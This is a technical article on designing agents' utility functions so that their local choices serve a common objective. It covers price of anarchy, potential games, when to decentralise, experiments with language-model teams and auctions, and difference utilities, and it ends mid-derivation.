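# Designing the utilities of many independent agents so that their choices serve a common objective

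## The design problem: one objective, many agents, and a utility for each

Utility design is a method for controlling a large system whose parts make their own decisions. The parts may be robots, sensors, satellites or software processes, and each chooses its actions on partial information, without instructions from a central computer. A single designer has one measure of how well the whole system is doing and gives each part a function to maximise, which may differ from that measure. The designer aims to choose the functions so that the system does well when every part pursues its own. In the language of game theory, which researchers in the field use, the parts are agents, the functions are their utilities, and the outcomes of interest are the states in which no agent has a reason to change what it is doing.

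*Tractable Mechanisms for Computing Near-Optimal Utility Functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) gives the example of Blackjack, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to put highly autonomous satellites into low Earth orbit. The satellites have to coordinate among themselves because messages from ground control are slow and unreliable. Engineers have applied the same approach to camera networks, power grids and teams of autonomous vehicles. In all these cases, an agent is "self-interested" only in the sense that it maximises whatever function the designer installed.

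### The model

Much of the theory concerns resource allocation, and Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) set out the standard model in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*. There are n agents and a finite set R of resources. Each resource r, such as a target, a road or a patch of ground to watch, has a value vᵣ ≥ 0. Agent i has a set Aᵢ of permitted actions, and each action is a set of one or more resources. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists one action for every agent, a₋ᵢ lists the actions of everyone except agent i, and |a|ᵣ is the number of agents that choose resource r.

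The global objective W rates joint actions. In the form used by Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, it is

W(a) = Σᵣ vᵣ · w(|a|ᵣ), with w(0) = 0.

The function w scales a resource's value according to how many agents use it. If a site counts once no matter how many agents visit it, then w(j) = 1 for all j ≥ 1. In vehicle-target assignment, a common test problem, w rises more gradually. Each vehicle destroys its target with probability p, so j vehicles destroy it with probability w(j) = 1 − (1 − p)ʲ. With p = 0.5, the first vehicle secures half the target's value, the second adds a quarter and the third an eighth. An objective with such diminishing returns is submodular.

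The assigned utility of agent i has a similar shape, but it covers only the resources that agent i has chosen:

Uᵢ(a) = Σ vᵣ · f(|a|ᵣ), summed over the resources r in aᵢ.

The designer's whole decision is now the list of numbers f(1), f(2), …, f(n). Two choices of f recur throughout the literature. Under the equal share rule, f(j) = w(j)/j, and the agents at a resource split its value evenly. Under marginal contribution, f(j) = w(j) − w(j − 1), and each agent receives the amount by which W would fall if that agent were absent. Either way, an agent needs to know only how many others are at the resources it could choose. Using one f for all agents looks like a restriction, but Paccagnan and colleagues note that letting f vary from agent to agent does not improve the efficiency of the equilibria. (Their result assumes that every agent can observe all the others.)

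A pure Nash equilibrium is a joint action a* from which no single agent can gain by moving alone:

Uᵢ(a*) ≥ Uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every action aᵢ in Aᵢ.

Such a point always exists in this model, because utilities of this form produce a potential game. That is a game with one common function Φ that changes by exactly the amount any deviating agent's utility changes. Here the function is

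Φ(a) = Σᵣ vᵣ · [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(|a|ᵣ)].

When an agent leaves one resource for another, Φ loses the last term at the old resource and gains a new term at the other, so it changes by the same amount as the agent's own utility. Every move that benefits the mover therefore raises Φ. There are finitely many joint actions, so a sequence of such moves must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. The argument does not require Φ to resemble W, so an equilibrium can be easy to reach and still be poor for the system. The argument also assumes that agents can see how many others share their resources. Singh and colleagues point out that some problems have no pure equilibrium once agents observe only part of the group.

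Two ratios measure how poor an equilibrium can be. Both compare W at an equilibrium with the best achievable W, and both take the least favourable problem G from a whole class of problems. Writing NE(G) for the set of pure Nash equilibria of G:

Price of anarchy = inf over G of [ min of W(a) for a in NE(G) ] / [ max of W(a) over all a ]

Price of stability = inf over G of [ max of W(a) for a in NE(G) ] / [ max of W(a) over all a ]

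The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum, and the price of stability compares the best equilibrium with it. When the objective is to be maximized, both ratios lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. A price of anarchy of 0.5 guarantees that every equilibrium of every problem in the class achieves at least half the optimal value. When the objective is a cost, the ratios are 1 or more, and lower is better. Much of the older literature uses the cost form. For example, Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that selfish routing on roads with affine costs (delay rises linearly with traffic) has a price of anarchy of at most 4/3, so total delay at equilibrium is at most a third above the minimum.

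The worst case over a class is a demanding standard, but the designer needs a guarantee that holds for whatever problem arises. Paccagnan and colleagues assume that the designer fixes f in advance, knowing what kind of objective each resource has but not how many agents will turn up, which resources will exist or which actions each agent will have. Maximising W directly is computationally intractable in general, so even a central planner would usually settle for an approximation. If the agents have a procedure that reaches an equilibrium, the price of anarchy is that procedure's approximation ratio.

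### Ten patrols and eleven sites

A small example shows how much depends on f. Ten patrol vehicles each choose one site to visit. All ten can reach a shared site worth 1.1. Each also has a private site, worth 0.1, that only it can reach. A site counts once however many patrols visit it, so w(j) = 1.

If k ≥ 1 patrols go to the shared site, then W = 1.1 + 0.1 × (10 − k). The best arrangement sends one patrol to the shared site and nine to their private sites, which gives W = 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0. If all ten go to the shared site, W is 1.1.

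| Patrols at the shared site | W | Utility of each patrol there, equal share | Utility of each patrol there, marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0 |

Under equal sharing, a patrol at its private site receives 0.1. If k patrols choose the shared site, each receives 1.1/k, which is at least 0.11 with ten patrols. Each patrol therefore does better at the shared site whatever the other nine do, and the only equilibrium has all ten there. W is then 1.1, compared with an optimum of 2.0, a ratio of 0.55. Because this is the only equilibrium, it is both the best and the worst, and no method of selecting among equilibria can improve the result.

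The potential function Φ shows why the patrols gather at the shared site. With all ten there, Φ is 1.1 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 3.22, compared with only 2.0 at the optimal arrangement. Each patrol that moves to the shared site raises Φ, but every one after the first lowers W by 0.1.

Under marginal contribution, by contrast, a patrol that shares the site adds nothing to W, so its utility there is 0 and it does better at its private site, where its utility is 0.1. If all ten patrols start at the shared site and move one at a time, nine leave, and each departure raises both the mover's utility and W by 0.1. The last patrol, now alone at the shared site, has a utility of 1.1 and stays. There are ten equilibria of this kind, one for each patrol that could remain, and W is 2.0 in all of them.

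A single problem can only set an upper limit on a rule's price of anarchy. This example therefore shows that equal sharing cannot guarantee more than 0.55 on any class of problems that includes it. Marginal contribution's perfect score here guarantees nothing about other problems. Paccagnan and colleagues report that the rule's price of anarchy on vehicle-target assignment is 1/2.

Giving every patrol W itself as its utility would work in this example, since a patrol that leaves the crowd raises W by 0.1 and so gains by leaving. But each patrol would then need a running account of all eleven sites. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, point out that as the number of agents grows, an agent that learns from experience can no longer separate its own effect on W from the effects of all the others, so it cannot tell which of its actions helped. Paccagnan and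 colleagues add that even when agents are fully informed, utilities that differ from W can carry a better worst-case guarantee than W does.

### Utilities and adjustment rules

The utilities alone do not determine how agents reach an equilibrium, so the designer must also choose the rule by which agents revise their actions over time. Marden and Shamma (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control*, distinguish utility functions, which define the agents' incentives, from learning dynamics, which define how agents react to one another's decisions.

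The patrol example shows why the second choice matters. Suppose the patrols still use marginal contribution as their utility, but all ten start at the shared site and revise their choices simultaneously instead of in turn. Each one finds nine others beside it, computes a utility of 0 for staying and 0.1 for leaving, and leaves. W falls to 1.0. In the next round, each patrol finds the shared site empty, computes a utility of 1.1 for going there, and returns. W alternates between 1.0 and 1.1 and never comes near 2.0, although the same utilities worked before. Letting the patrols take turns (best-response dynamics) removes the problem.

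For a long time, designers of most applications chose the utilities and the adjustment rule together, case by case. *An Architectural View of Game Theoretic Control* (Gopalakrishnan, 2010) proposed a way to separate them, so that each choice of utilities would not need its own adjustment rule. The thesis compares the design to an hourglass, like the structure of the internet, where many applications and many kinds of physical network connect through a single narrow protocol. In game-theoretic control, potential games can serve as the narrow waist. If the utilities produce a potential game, and the adjustment rule behaves well on any potential game, the designer of each can work without knowing what the other has chosen.

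The separation has limits, because the adjustment rule affects which of the two ratios is relevant. If a rule guarantees only that the agents reach some equilibrium, the price of anarchy is the relevant guarantee. Gopalakrishnan also describes log-linear learning, a rule in which agents occasionally make random mistakes. As the mistakes become rarer, the system spends nearly all its time at the joint actions that maximize Φ. With marginal contribution, Φ is W itself, so these joint actions also maximize W. With equal sharing among the ten patrols, Φ is highest when the patrols crowd the shared site, so a rule that maximizes Φ more reliably would lead to this inefficient outcome more reliably.

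How seriously to take a worst case also depends on how agents adjust. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) analyses well-known worst-case examples in which the bad equilibrium is unstable and learning agents move away from it, so the ratio is more pessimistic than typical behaviour. The patrol example has no such instability under equal sharing, because joining the crowd is always every agent's best choice.

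### Designed agents and inherited ones

Game theory was first developed to describe people and firms, and most of its vocabulary still reflects that use. Shamma (2009), in *Game Theoretic Learning for Networked Control Systems*, separates a descriptive agenda from a prescriptive one. In the descriptive agenda, the analyst takes the players, their options and their preferences as given and tries to work out what will happen, as in studies of traffic, auctions, voting and the spread of conventions. In the prescriptive agenda, an engineer designs the players, options and preferences, as in weapon-target assignment, data routing and mobile sensor coverage. Wolpert and Tumer draw the same contrast between a forward problem, which is to find the global behaviour that given local rules produce, and an inverse problem, which is to find local rules that produce a desired global behaviour.

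Mechanism design is the branch of economics closest to this task, and it is also an inverse problem. A mechanism designer, too, wants a good collective outcome and sets incentives. In mechanism design, however, the agents already have their own preferences, which only they know. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022), a tutorial for engineers, presents this private information as the central difficulty, because a rational agent will not report it truthfully without compensation. The economist Leonid Hurwicz developed a method for drawing out the information with suitable incentives.

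Suppose that ten rival security firms owned the ten patrols, and that each firm alone knew what its private site was worth. To find the best assignment, the designer would have to ask the firms for those values. A firm that earned more at the shared site could claim that its private site was worthless, so the designer would need payments or an auction to make honest reports more profitable. A designer who programs the patrols does not have this problem, because the designer writes their utility functions. Wolpert and Tumer contrast this position with that of an anti-trust regulator, who can only add penalties to the motives firms already have. They write that in designing a collective, "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal".

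The designer is also free to ignore budget balance, the requirement that people's shares of a real cost or profit add up to the total. Utilities in a program are only numbers, so their sum doesn't matter. When all ten patrols are at the shared site, their marginal contributions sum to 0 while W is 1.1, and this is why the patrols disperse. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that smoothness, a standard technique for bounding the price of anarchy, gives useful bounds only for budget-balanced utilities. A good part of the existing theory is therefore poorly suited to the engineering problem.

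A road authority can influence drivers with tolls, but it cannot change their destinations or their impatience. An operator of delivery drones, by contrast, can set the drones' objectives directly. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2022), in *Utility and mechanism design in multi-agent systems*, survey both cases together, since in both the task is to shape preferences so that local choices produce a good overall result. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, treats them in separate halves of a doctoral thesis. AI agents are harder to classify because they can fall under either case, depending on who builds them. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, study agents that different stakeholders design to serve their own interests, and they argue for a mediator to promote social welfare. Utility design instead has a single designer with authority over every agent's objective.

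### Origins

Individually sensible choices can add up to a poor result, an observation much older than the field. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) traces it back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two works from 1999 made it usable in engineering.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed measuring the loss by the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum, and derived bounds on it for several agents sharing a very simple network. Papadimitriou introduced the now familiar term "price of anarchy" for this ratio in 2001, and the 2009 journal version of the 1999 paper uses it in the abstract.

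The other was a programme for designing the agents. Wolpert and Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, asked how to set the reward functions of many reinforcement learners (programs that improve by trial and error from a reward signal) so that the "world utility" of the whole system is high. They called such a system a collective intelligence. They had in mind applications such as constellations of communication satellites, groups of planetary exploration vehicles and the routing of network traffic, but the successes they reported in 1999 were on artificial test problems. Their world utility is defined over entire histories of the system, so it is broader than the one-shot W of the resource allocation model.

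Control theorists brought the two together over the following decade. Gopalakrishnan wrote the 2010 thesis at Caltech under Adam Wierman, after working with Jason Marden. The thesis takes one of its utility designs from Wolpert and Tumer and evaluates it by the price of anarchy and the price of stability. *Game Theory and Distributed Control* (Marden and Shamma, 2015) surveys the resulting work for an economics handbook. In 2018 Paccagnan and colleagues reduced the choice of f to a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In 2025 Singh and colleagues extended that method to agents who can observe only some of the others.

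## Deciding whether to decentralise: where central coordination fails and where it does not

Designing utilities for many agents only makes sense if a central coordinator would do worse. Under central coordination, one computer collects what the agents know, chooses the whole joint action and sends each agent its orders. *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) calls it "widely accepted" that modern multi-agent systems cannot rely on central control. The usual objections are that there are too many joint actions to search, the optimisation problem is NP-hard, collecting information takes a lot of time and resources, some data is private, and the system stops working if the coordinator fails. The arguments from computation are much weaker than they look. The arguments from information, privacy and robustness depend on facts about the particular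 system, which a designer can check.

### The number of joint actions

No computer can list all 10¹⁰⁰ joint actions of 100 agents with 10 actions each, but a good algorithm rarely needs to. If W is a sum of terms that each depend on only one agent's action, a central computer can find the best joint action by checking 100 × 10 = 1,000 options. Structure can help even when one agent's choice limits the others'. Suppose 100 vehicles must each take a different one of 100 targets, and the value of every pairing is known. There are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds the best one in roughly a million steps.

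The space of joint actions is also the same size for central and decentralised coordination. Agents that take turns improving their own utilities visit a tiny part of it, and a central computer with the same information can simulate those turns and so reach any joint action that the agents can reach.

### Hard problems and good approximations

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. One example is maximum coverage, the task of picking k sets from a collection so that together they cover as much value as possible. Maximum coverage is the special case of the resource allocation model in which k agents have identical lists of actions and a resource counts once however many agents choose it.

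A central computer can still find a good solution to the maximum coverage problem. The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the set that adds the most value to those already chosen. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that this always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63%. Feige proved in 1998 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless P = NP.

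The greedy guarantee drops to one half when agents have different actions available. Suppose site A is worth 1.00 and site B 0.99, and that the first vehicle can reach both but the second only A. A greedy planner that starts with the first vehicle sends it to A, so the second can add nothing. W is then 1.00, whereas sending the first vehicle to B and the second to A would give 1.99. More elaborate central algorithms bring the guarantee back to 63%. Greedy assignment is still optimal in the example of ten patrols and eleven sites, where it sends one patrol to the shared site and the other nine to their private sites.

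Feige's result also limits the agents. If some set of easily computed utilities always led agents, within a polynomial number of moves, to an equilibrium worth more than 63% of the best coverage, a central computer could simulate those moves and exceed Feige's limit. NP-hardness is therefore not a reason to prefer either approach, and the designer has to compare the central algorithm's guarantee with the price of anarchy of the utilities. Finding an equilibrium can also be intractable for the agents.

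### Planning when each agent sees only part of the situation

When agents act over many steps and see different things, computing the best decentralised plan is harder than computing the best central one. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved this for a standard family of models in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000). In a Markov decision process (MDP), a single controller sees the full state at every step, acts, and collects rewards. In a partially observable one (POMDP), the controller sees only signals about the state. In a decentralised one (DEC-POMDP), several agents share one reward, but each must act on its own observations alone. The problem is to decide whether some plan earns at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states.

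| Who sees what | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One controller sees the full state (MDP) | P-complete |
| One controller sees partial signals (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents see separate partial signals (DEC-POMDP) | NEXP-complete |
| Three or more agents whose signals together reveal the state (DEC-MDP) | NEXP-complete |
| A DEC-MDP in which no agent affects another's movements or observations | NP-complete |

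NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the NEXP-complete cases, even if P equals NP. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. Two agents each see one randomly chosen position on an enormous grid, and each must name a tile to put there. They receive a penalty if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. Neither agent knows the other's position, so the pair can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow one valid tiling of the entire grid. A single controller that saw both positions would need only two compatible tiles. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives the general reason this is hard. A single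 controller can compress everything it has seen into one estimate of the state, but separate agents have no such estimate in common.

Planning would be easier if agents could pool their observations with negligible overhead. The results would be at least as good, because a central controller can always copy what separate agents would have done. This suggests that the complexity of planning favours central control wherever communication overhead is low.

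The result applies to finding optimal plans in the worst case, so it does not rule out decentralised systems in practice. The last row of the table comes from *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), which found that complexity falls as the agents interact less. If the agents also share a single goal state and have uniform costs, the problem is P-complete. Utility design seeks an equilibrium with a guarantee, which is a weaker goal than an optimal plan. Bernstein and colleagues assume that a central planner works out every agent's policy in advance, and utility design similarly has a central stage in which the designer chooses f. In both cases, only the decisions made during operation are decentralised.

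### Information and delay

The strongest case against a central coordinator is that communication takes time and bandwidth. The best-known version comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued against central economic planning in 1945. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises it, no single mind has all the knowledge that good allocation requires. Much of that knowledge is local and hard to put into words, and conditions change, so a planner also reacts too late. Only part of this argument applies to machines. All of a patrol vehicle's knowledge is data that it can transmit, but bandwidth and reaction time are still problems.

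Ballotta and colleagues worked out when delay is serious enough to matter. In their basic model, the agents form a ring and try to agree on a common value while random disturbances push them apart. Each agent corrects itself using measurements from its n nearest neighbours on either side. A larger n gives it more information, but all measurements travel over a shared wireless channel and arrive with a delay τₙ that increases with n. Performance is the long-run variance of the agents around their average, so lower is better. It has two parts:

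J_total(n) = J_network(n) + J_latency(n)

J_network falls and J_latency rises as agents use measurements from more neighbours. In the central arrangement, every agent uses measurements from all the others.

Delay is harmful because an agent that reacts to old measurements overcorrects. For the simplest agents in the model, the system is stable only if every feedback strength stays below π/(2τₙ), where τₙ is the delay, so doubling the delay halves the maximum stable feedback strength. For a ring of five agents, the formulas give a minimum variance of about 6.1 times the delay with all-to-all communication, and about 7.3 times a shorter delay when agents communicate only with their immediate neighbours. Neighbour-only control therefore achieves lower variance once all-to-all communication makes the delay more than about 19% longer.

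The advantage disappears if the delay does not grow with the number of links. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) found that it is best to use every agent's measurements when the delay is constant. A designer therefore needs to measure how delay increases as more agents report, because knowing that a network is large or has some delay is not enough to decide.

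### Privacy and the single point of failure

Privacy is a reason to keep data where it is, but a coordinator may be able to work without most of it. To assign the ten patrols, it needs the value of each site but no camera footage. Decentralised agents also disclose information, since a patrol has to know how many others are at a site under both equal sharing and marginal contribution. If one organisation owns all the agents, the remaining concerns are interception and legal limits on moving data. If the agents have different owners who could gain by misreporting, this becomes a mechanism design problem.

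The single point of failure is a more serious objection, although redundancy partly addresses it. If a coordinator works 99% of the time, adding a backup that fails independently raises this to 99.99%. A backup does not help when the link between the coordinator and the agents goes down, as it may for satellites that depend on a ground station. Agents with their own utilities can carry on without the link. Suppose the ten patrols use marginal contribution and the one at the shared site breaks down. Any of the other nine can raise its utility from 0.1 to 1.1 by moving there. Once one does so, without needing an order, W is 1.9, only 0.1 lower than before the breakdown.

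However, a coordinator can catch mistakes before they spread. If every agent runs the same faulty program, having many agents gives no protection. Experiments with language models have begun to measure this trade-off.

### Teams of language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model plans, calls tools such as a web search, and reacts to the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs a program simply joined together, agents under an orchestrator that assigned and checked their work, peers that debated one another, and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and peer contact. They tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks (one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks). They kept prompts, tools and computing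 budgets the same throughout.

The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks and the relative change for three kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
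| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On the sixth benchmark, which involves command-line work, the orchestrator reduced success by 19.2% and independent agents raised it by 1.7%. The average effect of using a team, across all benchmarks and team types, was −0.3%.

Much of the spread comes from whether the task divides into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. The orchestrator split it into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although a single agent could do the job in three turns. The choice between an orchestrator and peers mattered much less. Average success was 46.3% with an orchestrator, 47.7%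 with peers and 46.6% with one agent, and both kinds of team took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent.

The study's most quoted figures are that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These are trace-level estimates, based on the text the agents produce, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Measured by finished tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Error amplification also did not predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination. The independent agents are a poor stand-in for a well-designed decentralised system, because they could not observe one another and nobody compared their answers.

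The best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent is already good. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The study's strongest models date from 2025. Newer models succeed alone on more tasks, so if the threshold still holds, teams are now worth using on fewer tasks.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) had teams of one to five agents write 20 short functions for a shared code library. In one experiment, a program assigned the functions before the run, and in the other, the agents chose their own. The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 times with preassigned work. It was 0.88 times when the agents chose, so the typical team was then slower than one agent. The median number of failed tests was 4 with preassigned work and 19 without it.

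Self-coordinating agents overwrote each other's files and spent whole rounds discussing what to do next. In one run, all three agents claimed the same function in the first round, and two of them announced different rounding rules for it. Like the ten patrols that moved simultaneously, these identical agents saw the same opening and took it at the same time. Self-coordination can also require many more communication links. If every agent talks to every other, five agents need 10 links and 100 agents need 4,950, whereas a coordinator needs only one link to each agent.

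The one clear disadvantage of preassignment was that no other agent could take over a slow agent's work. The typical wait for the slowest agent was 2.64 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds in self-coordinating teams. The comparison also made central coordination easy, because the program that divided the work was given the dependencies between functions in advance. In a real project, someone has to find them out. Mieczkowski and colleagues mention the single point of failure, but they did not test what happens when an agent or a coordinator breaks down.

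A team can also combine central and decentralised coordination. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 settings between fully central and fully decentralised, with five agents and one model. In five of six cases, an intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best intermediate setting scored 66.7%, full centralisation 61.9% and full decentralisation 48.1%. The exception was BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, where full decentralisation scored 95.3%.

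This is weaker support for mixed control than it seems, because the intermediate settings also break each problem into parts first, while the two extremes do not. On BBH, accuracy rose from 21.7% at the central extreme to 75.0% at the next setting. That setting still sends practically every part to the central controller, so the improvement probably came from breaking up the problem. Peng and colleagues say their results do not show that mixing the two forms of control causes the gains.

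### Markets of agents

The team experiments mostly vary who talks to whom and who assigns the work. The agents all receive the same overall task and are not given different functions to maximise, so the results provide little evidence about how well-designed utilities would perform. Researchers have begun training language-model teams on individual rewards.

Markets come closer to utility design. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built one in which agents buy and sell a half-finished task. The highest bidder takes over the task, works on it and auctions the result to the next agent. Each agent's utility is its profit, which is the resale price plus any final reward, minus the purchase price and the cost of running the model. An early agent therefore earns more when its work is more useful to later agents.

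In a test that required finding information held by different publishers, the market succeeded on 73.4% of tasks. A single central agent using the same small model succeeded on 48.4%, and one using a much stronger model succeeded on 78.8% at about ten times the market's cost. On another question-answering test, the market scored 85.0% and the central agent using the same small model scored 84.8%.

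The good results depended on details of the design. When only one agent could carry out each step of a test task, it had no competitors and bid almost nothing, so the agents before it could not cover their costs and the market collapsed. When the agents learned to bid with a different algorithm but the same profit motive, success on the publisher test fell from 73.4% to 40.0%, below the central agent's rate. The market also kept a central component, a model that rated how relevant each agent was to the current task.

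Other market designs keep more central control. In Liu and colleagues' *Markets, not planners* (2026), as Gemp and colleagues describe it, contractors bid for tasks and can subcontract parts of them. A single model estimates what the work is worth, and the participants estimate only their own costs. In Qi, Su and colleagues' *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents that run out of money drop out, but according to Gemp and colleagues, the agents do not adjust their behaviour to earn more. Their balances determine which agents survive rather than giving each agent a utility to maximise.

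A market is useful only if the bids carry information that a coordinator lacks. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) note in *MarketBench* that agents must be able to estimate their own costs and limits accurately. Language models are poor at this without further training, so Gemp and colleagues trained a small separate network to bid on each agent's behalf.

### A checklist for the choice

1. **Try a central algorithm first.** If one computer can get the necessary information in time, use the best available approximation as the baseline. Large numbers of joint actions and NP-hardness are not sufficient reasons to give it up.
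2. **Measure the delay.** Find out how it grows as more agents report, and compare it with how quickly conditions change.
3. **Cut the link.** Work out what the agents would do without the coordinator. If a backup computer solves the problem, decentralisation may be unnecessary. If the connection itself is unreliable, agents need to be able to decide for themselves.
4. **Look at how the work divides.** Independent parts suit many agents. A fixed sequence of steps usually suits one.
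5. **Decide who will catch mistakes.** If no coordinator checks the work, another part of the system has to.
6. **Check who owns the agents.** Utility design is an option only if the designer controls their objectives.
7. **Consider splitting the decision.** A central program can set utilities or divide up work that changes slowly, and leave the agents to make the choices that depend on fresh local information.

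## Giving each agent credit for the difference it makes

In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert look for two properties in an assigned utility. The first is alignment, which means that when an agent raises its own utility by changing its action, the common objective W should rise too. The second is learnability, which means that the agent should be able to see the effect of its own action in its utility. They compare the agents to employees with stock options. Options align employees with the company, but work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their own work moves the share price.

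Many obvious utilities have only one of these properties. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) presents this as a dilemma. Agents that all learn from one global reward learn to cooperate, but their learning signal gets noisier as their number grows. Agents with separate local rewards learn faster, but may settle on behaviour that is bad for the group. Difference utilities, which subtract from W whatever the agent cannot influence, are meant to have both properties.

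### Alignment

A utility Uᵢ is aligned with W if

Uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(c, a₋ᵢ) if and only if W(b, a₋ᵢ) ≥ W(c, a₋ᵢ)

for every pair of actions b and c open to agent i, and every combination a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions. Wolpert and Tumer call a system "factored" when all its agents have utilities like this. The definition considers one agent moving at a time. It allows a move that badly damages another agent's utility, as long as W goes up.

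A weaker condition requires only that any change that makes every agent better off also raises W. Wolpert and Tumer point out that systems that meet this condition can still end up at the worst possible value of W. Their example is rush-hour traffic, in which every driver tries to arrive quickly and the road jams. Equal sharing meets the condition because the agents' shares add up to W, but the ten patrols still have the same problem. A patrol that moves to the shared site gains at the expense of the patrols already there, and the condition covers only changes that benefit everyone.

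Wolpert and Tumer also showed that every aligned utility is an increasing function of W. The form of that function can depend on what the other agents do but not on the agent's own action. The simplest choice is to use W itself as every agent's utility, since an agent that raises its utility then also raises W.

### Why agents learn slowly from W

Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which adds one more unit to W than the other. Each of 100 other agents adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Even when the agent repeats the same action, W then has a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10.

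The agent tries each action m times and compares the two averages. The difference between the averages has a variance of 100/m + 100/m = 200/m, so its standard error is √(200/m). For the one-unit gain to stand out by two standard errors,

2 × √(200/m) = 1, which gives m = 800.

The agent needs about 800 trials of each action. The number grows in proportion to the size of the group, from 80 trials with 10 other agents to 8,000 with 1,000. In practice, the other agents are also learning, so the early trials may be out of date before the agent finishes.

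Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured this effect in a simple congestion game. Each agent puts one unit of demand on one of several resources, and all the agents receive the same penalty for overcrowding. Each agent estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its behaviour. The variance of this estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

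Agents in a small team can learn from W. If each of the other nine patrols tosses a coin to choose between the shared site and its own private site, a patrol that learns from W needs about 19 trials of each option to find out that its private site is usually the better choice.

Wolpert and Tumer define learnability as a ratio of signal to noise. The top of the ratio is the average change in Uᵢ when agent i switches to other actions and everyone else stays put. The bottom is the average change in Uᵢ when the others switch and agent i stays put:

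learnability = average of |Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(a)| / average of |Uᵢ(aᵢ, a′₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(a)|

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, they replaced this with a measure of poor learnability, which they call opacity. It turns the ratio upside down and averages over alternative joint actions a′, weighted by their probability:

opacity = average of ( |Uᵢ(aᵢ, a′₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(a)| / |Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(a)| )

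An opacity of zero means that nothing the other agents do affects the agent's utility. Wolpert and Tumer proved a bound relating expected opacity to how good an agent's choices are likely to be compared with its other options. Low opacity does not strictly guarantee good choices, but they found the bound to be tight in practice.

A utility cannot always be both perfectly aligned and perfectly learnable. Suppose W = x × y, where one agent chooses x, another chooses y, and both numbers can be positive or negative. A perfectly learnable utility for the first agent would depend on x alone. But a larger x raises W when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative, so no function of x alone can be aligned with W. Wolpert and Tumer suggest giving more weight to alignment as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that they do not settle at the wrong one.

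### The difference utility

A difference utility is W minus any term that does not depend on the agent's own action:

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − hᵢ(a₋ᵢ)

The subtracted term hᵢ can be any function of what the others do. When agent i switches from action c to action b, it cancels:

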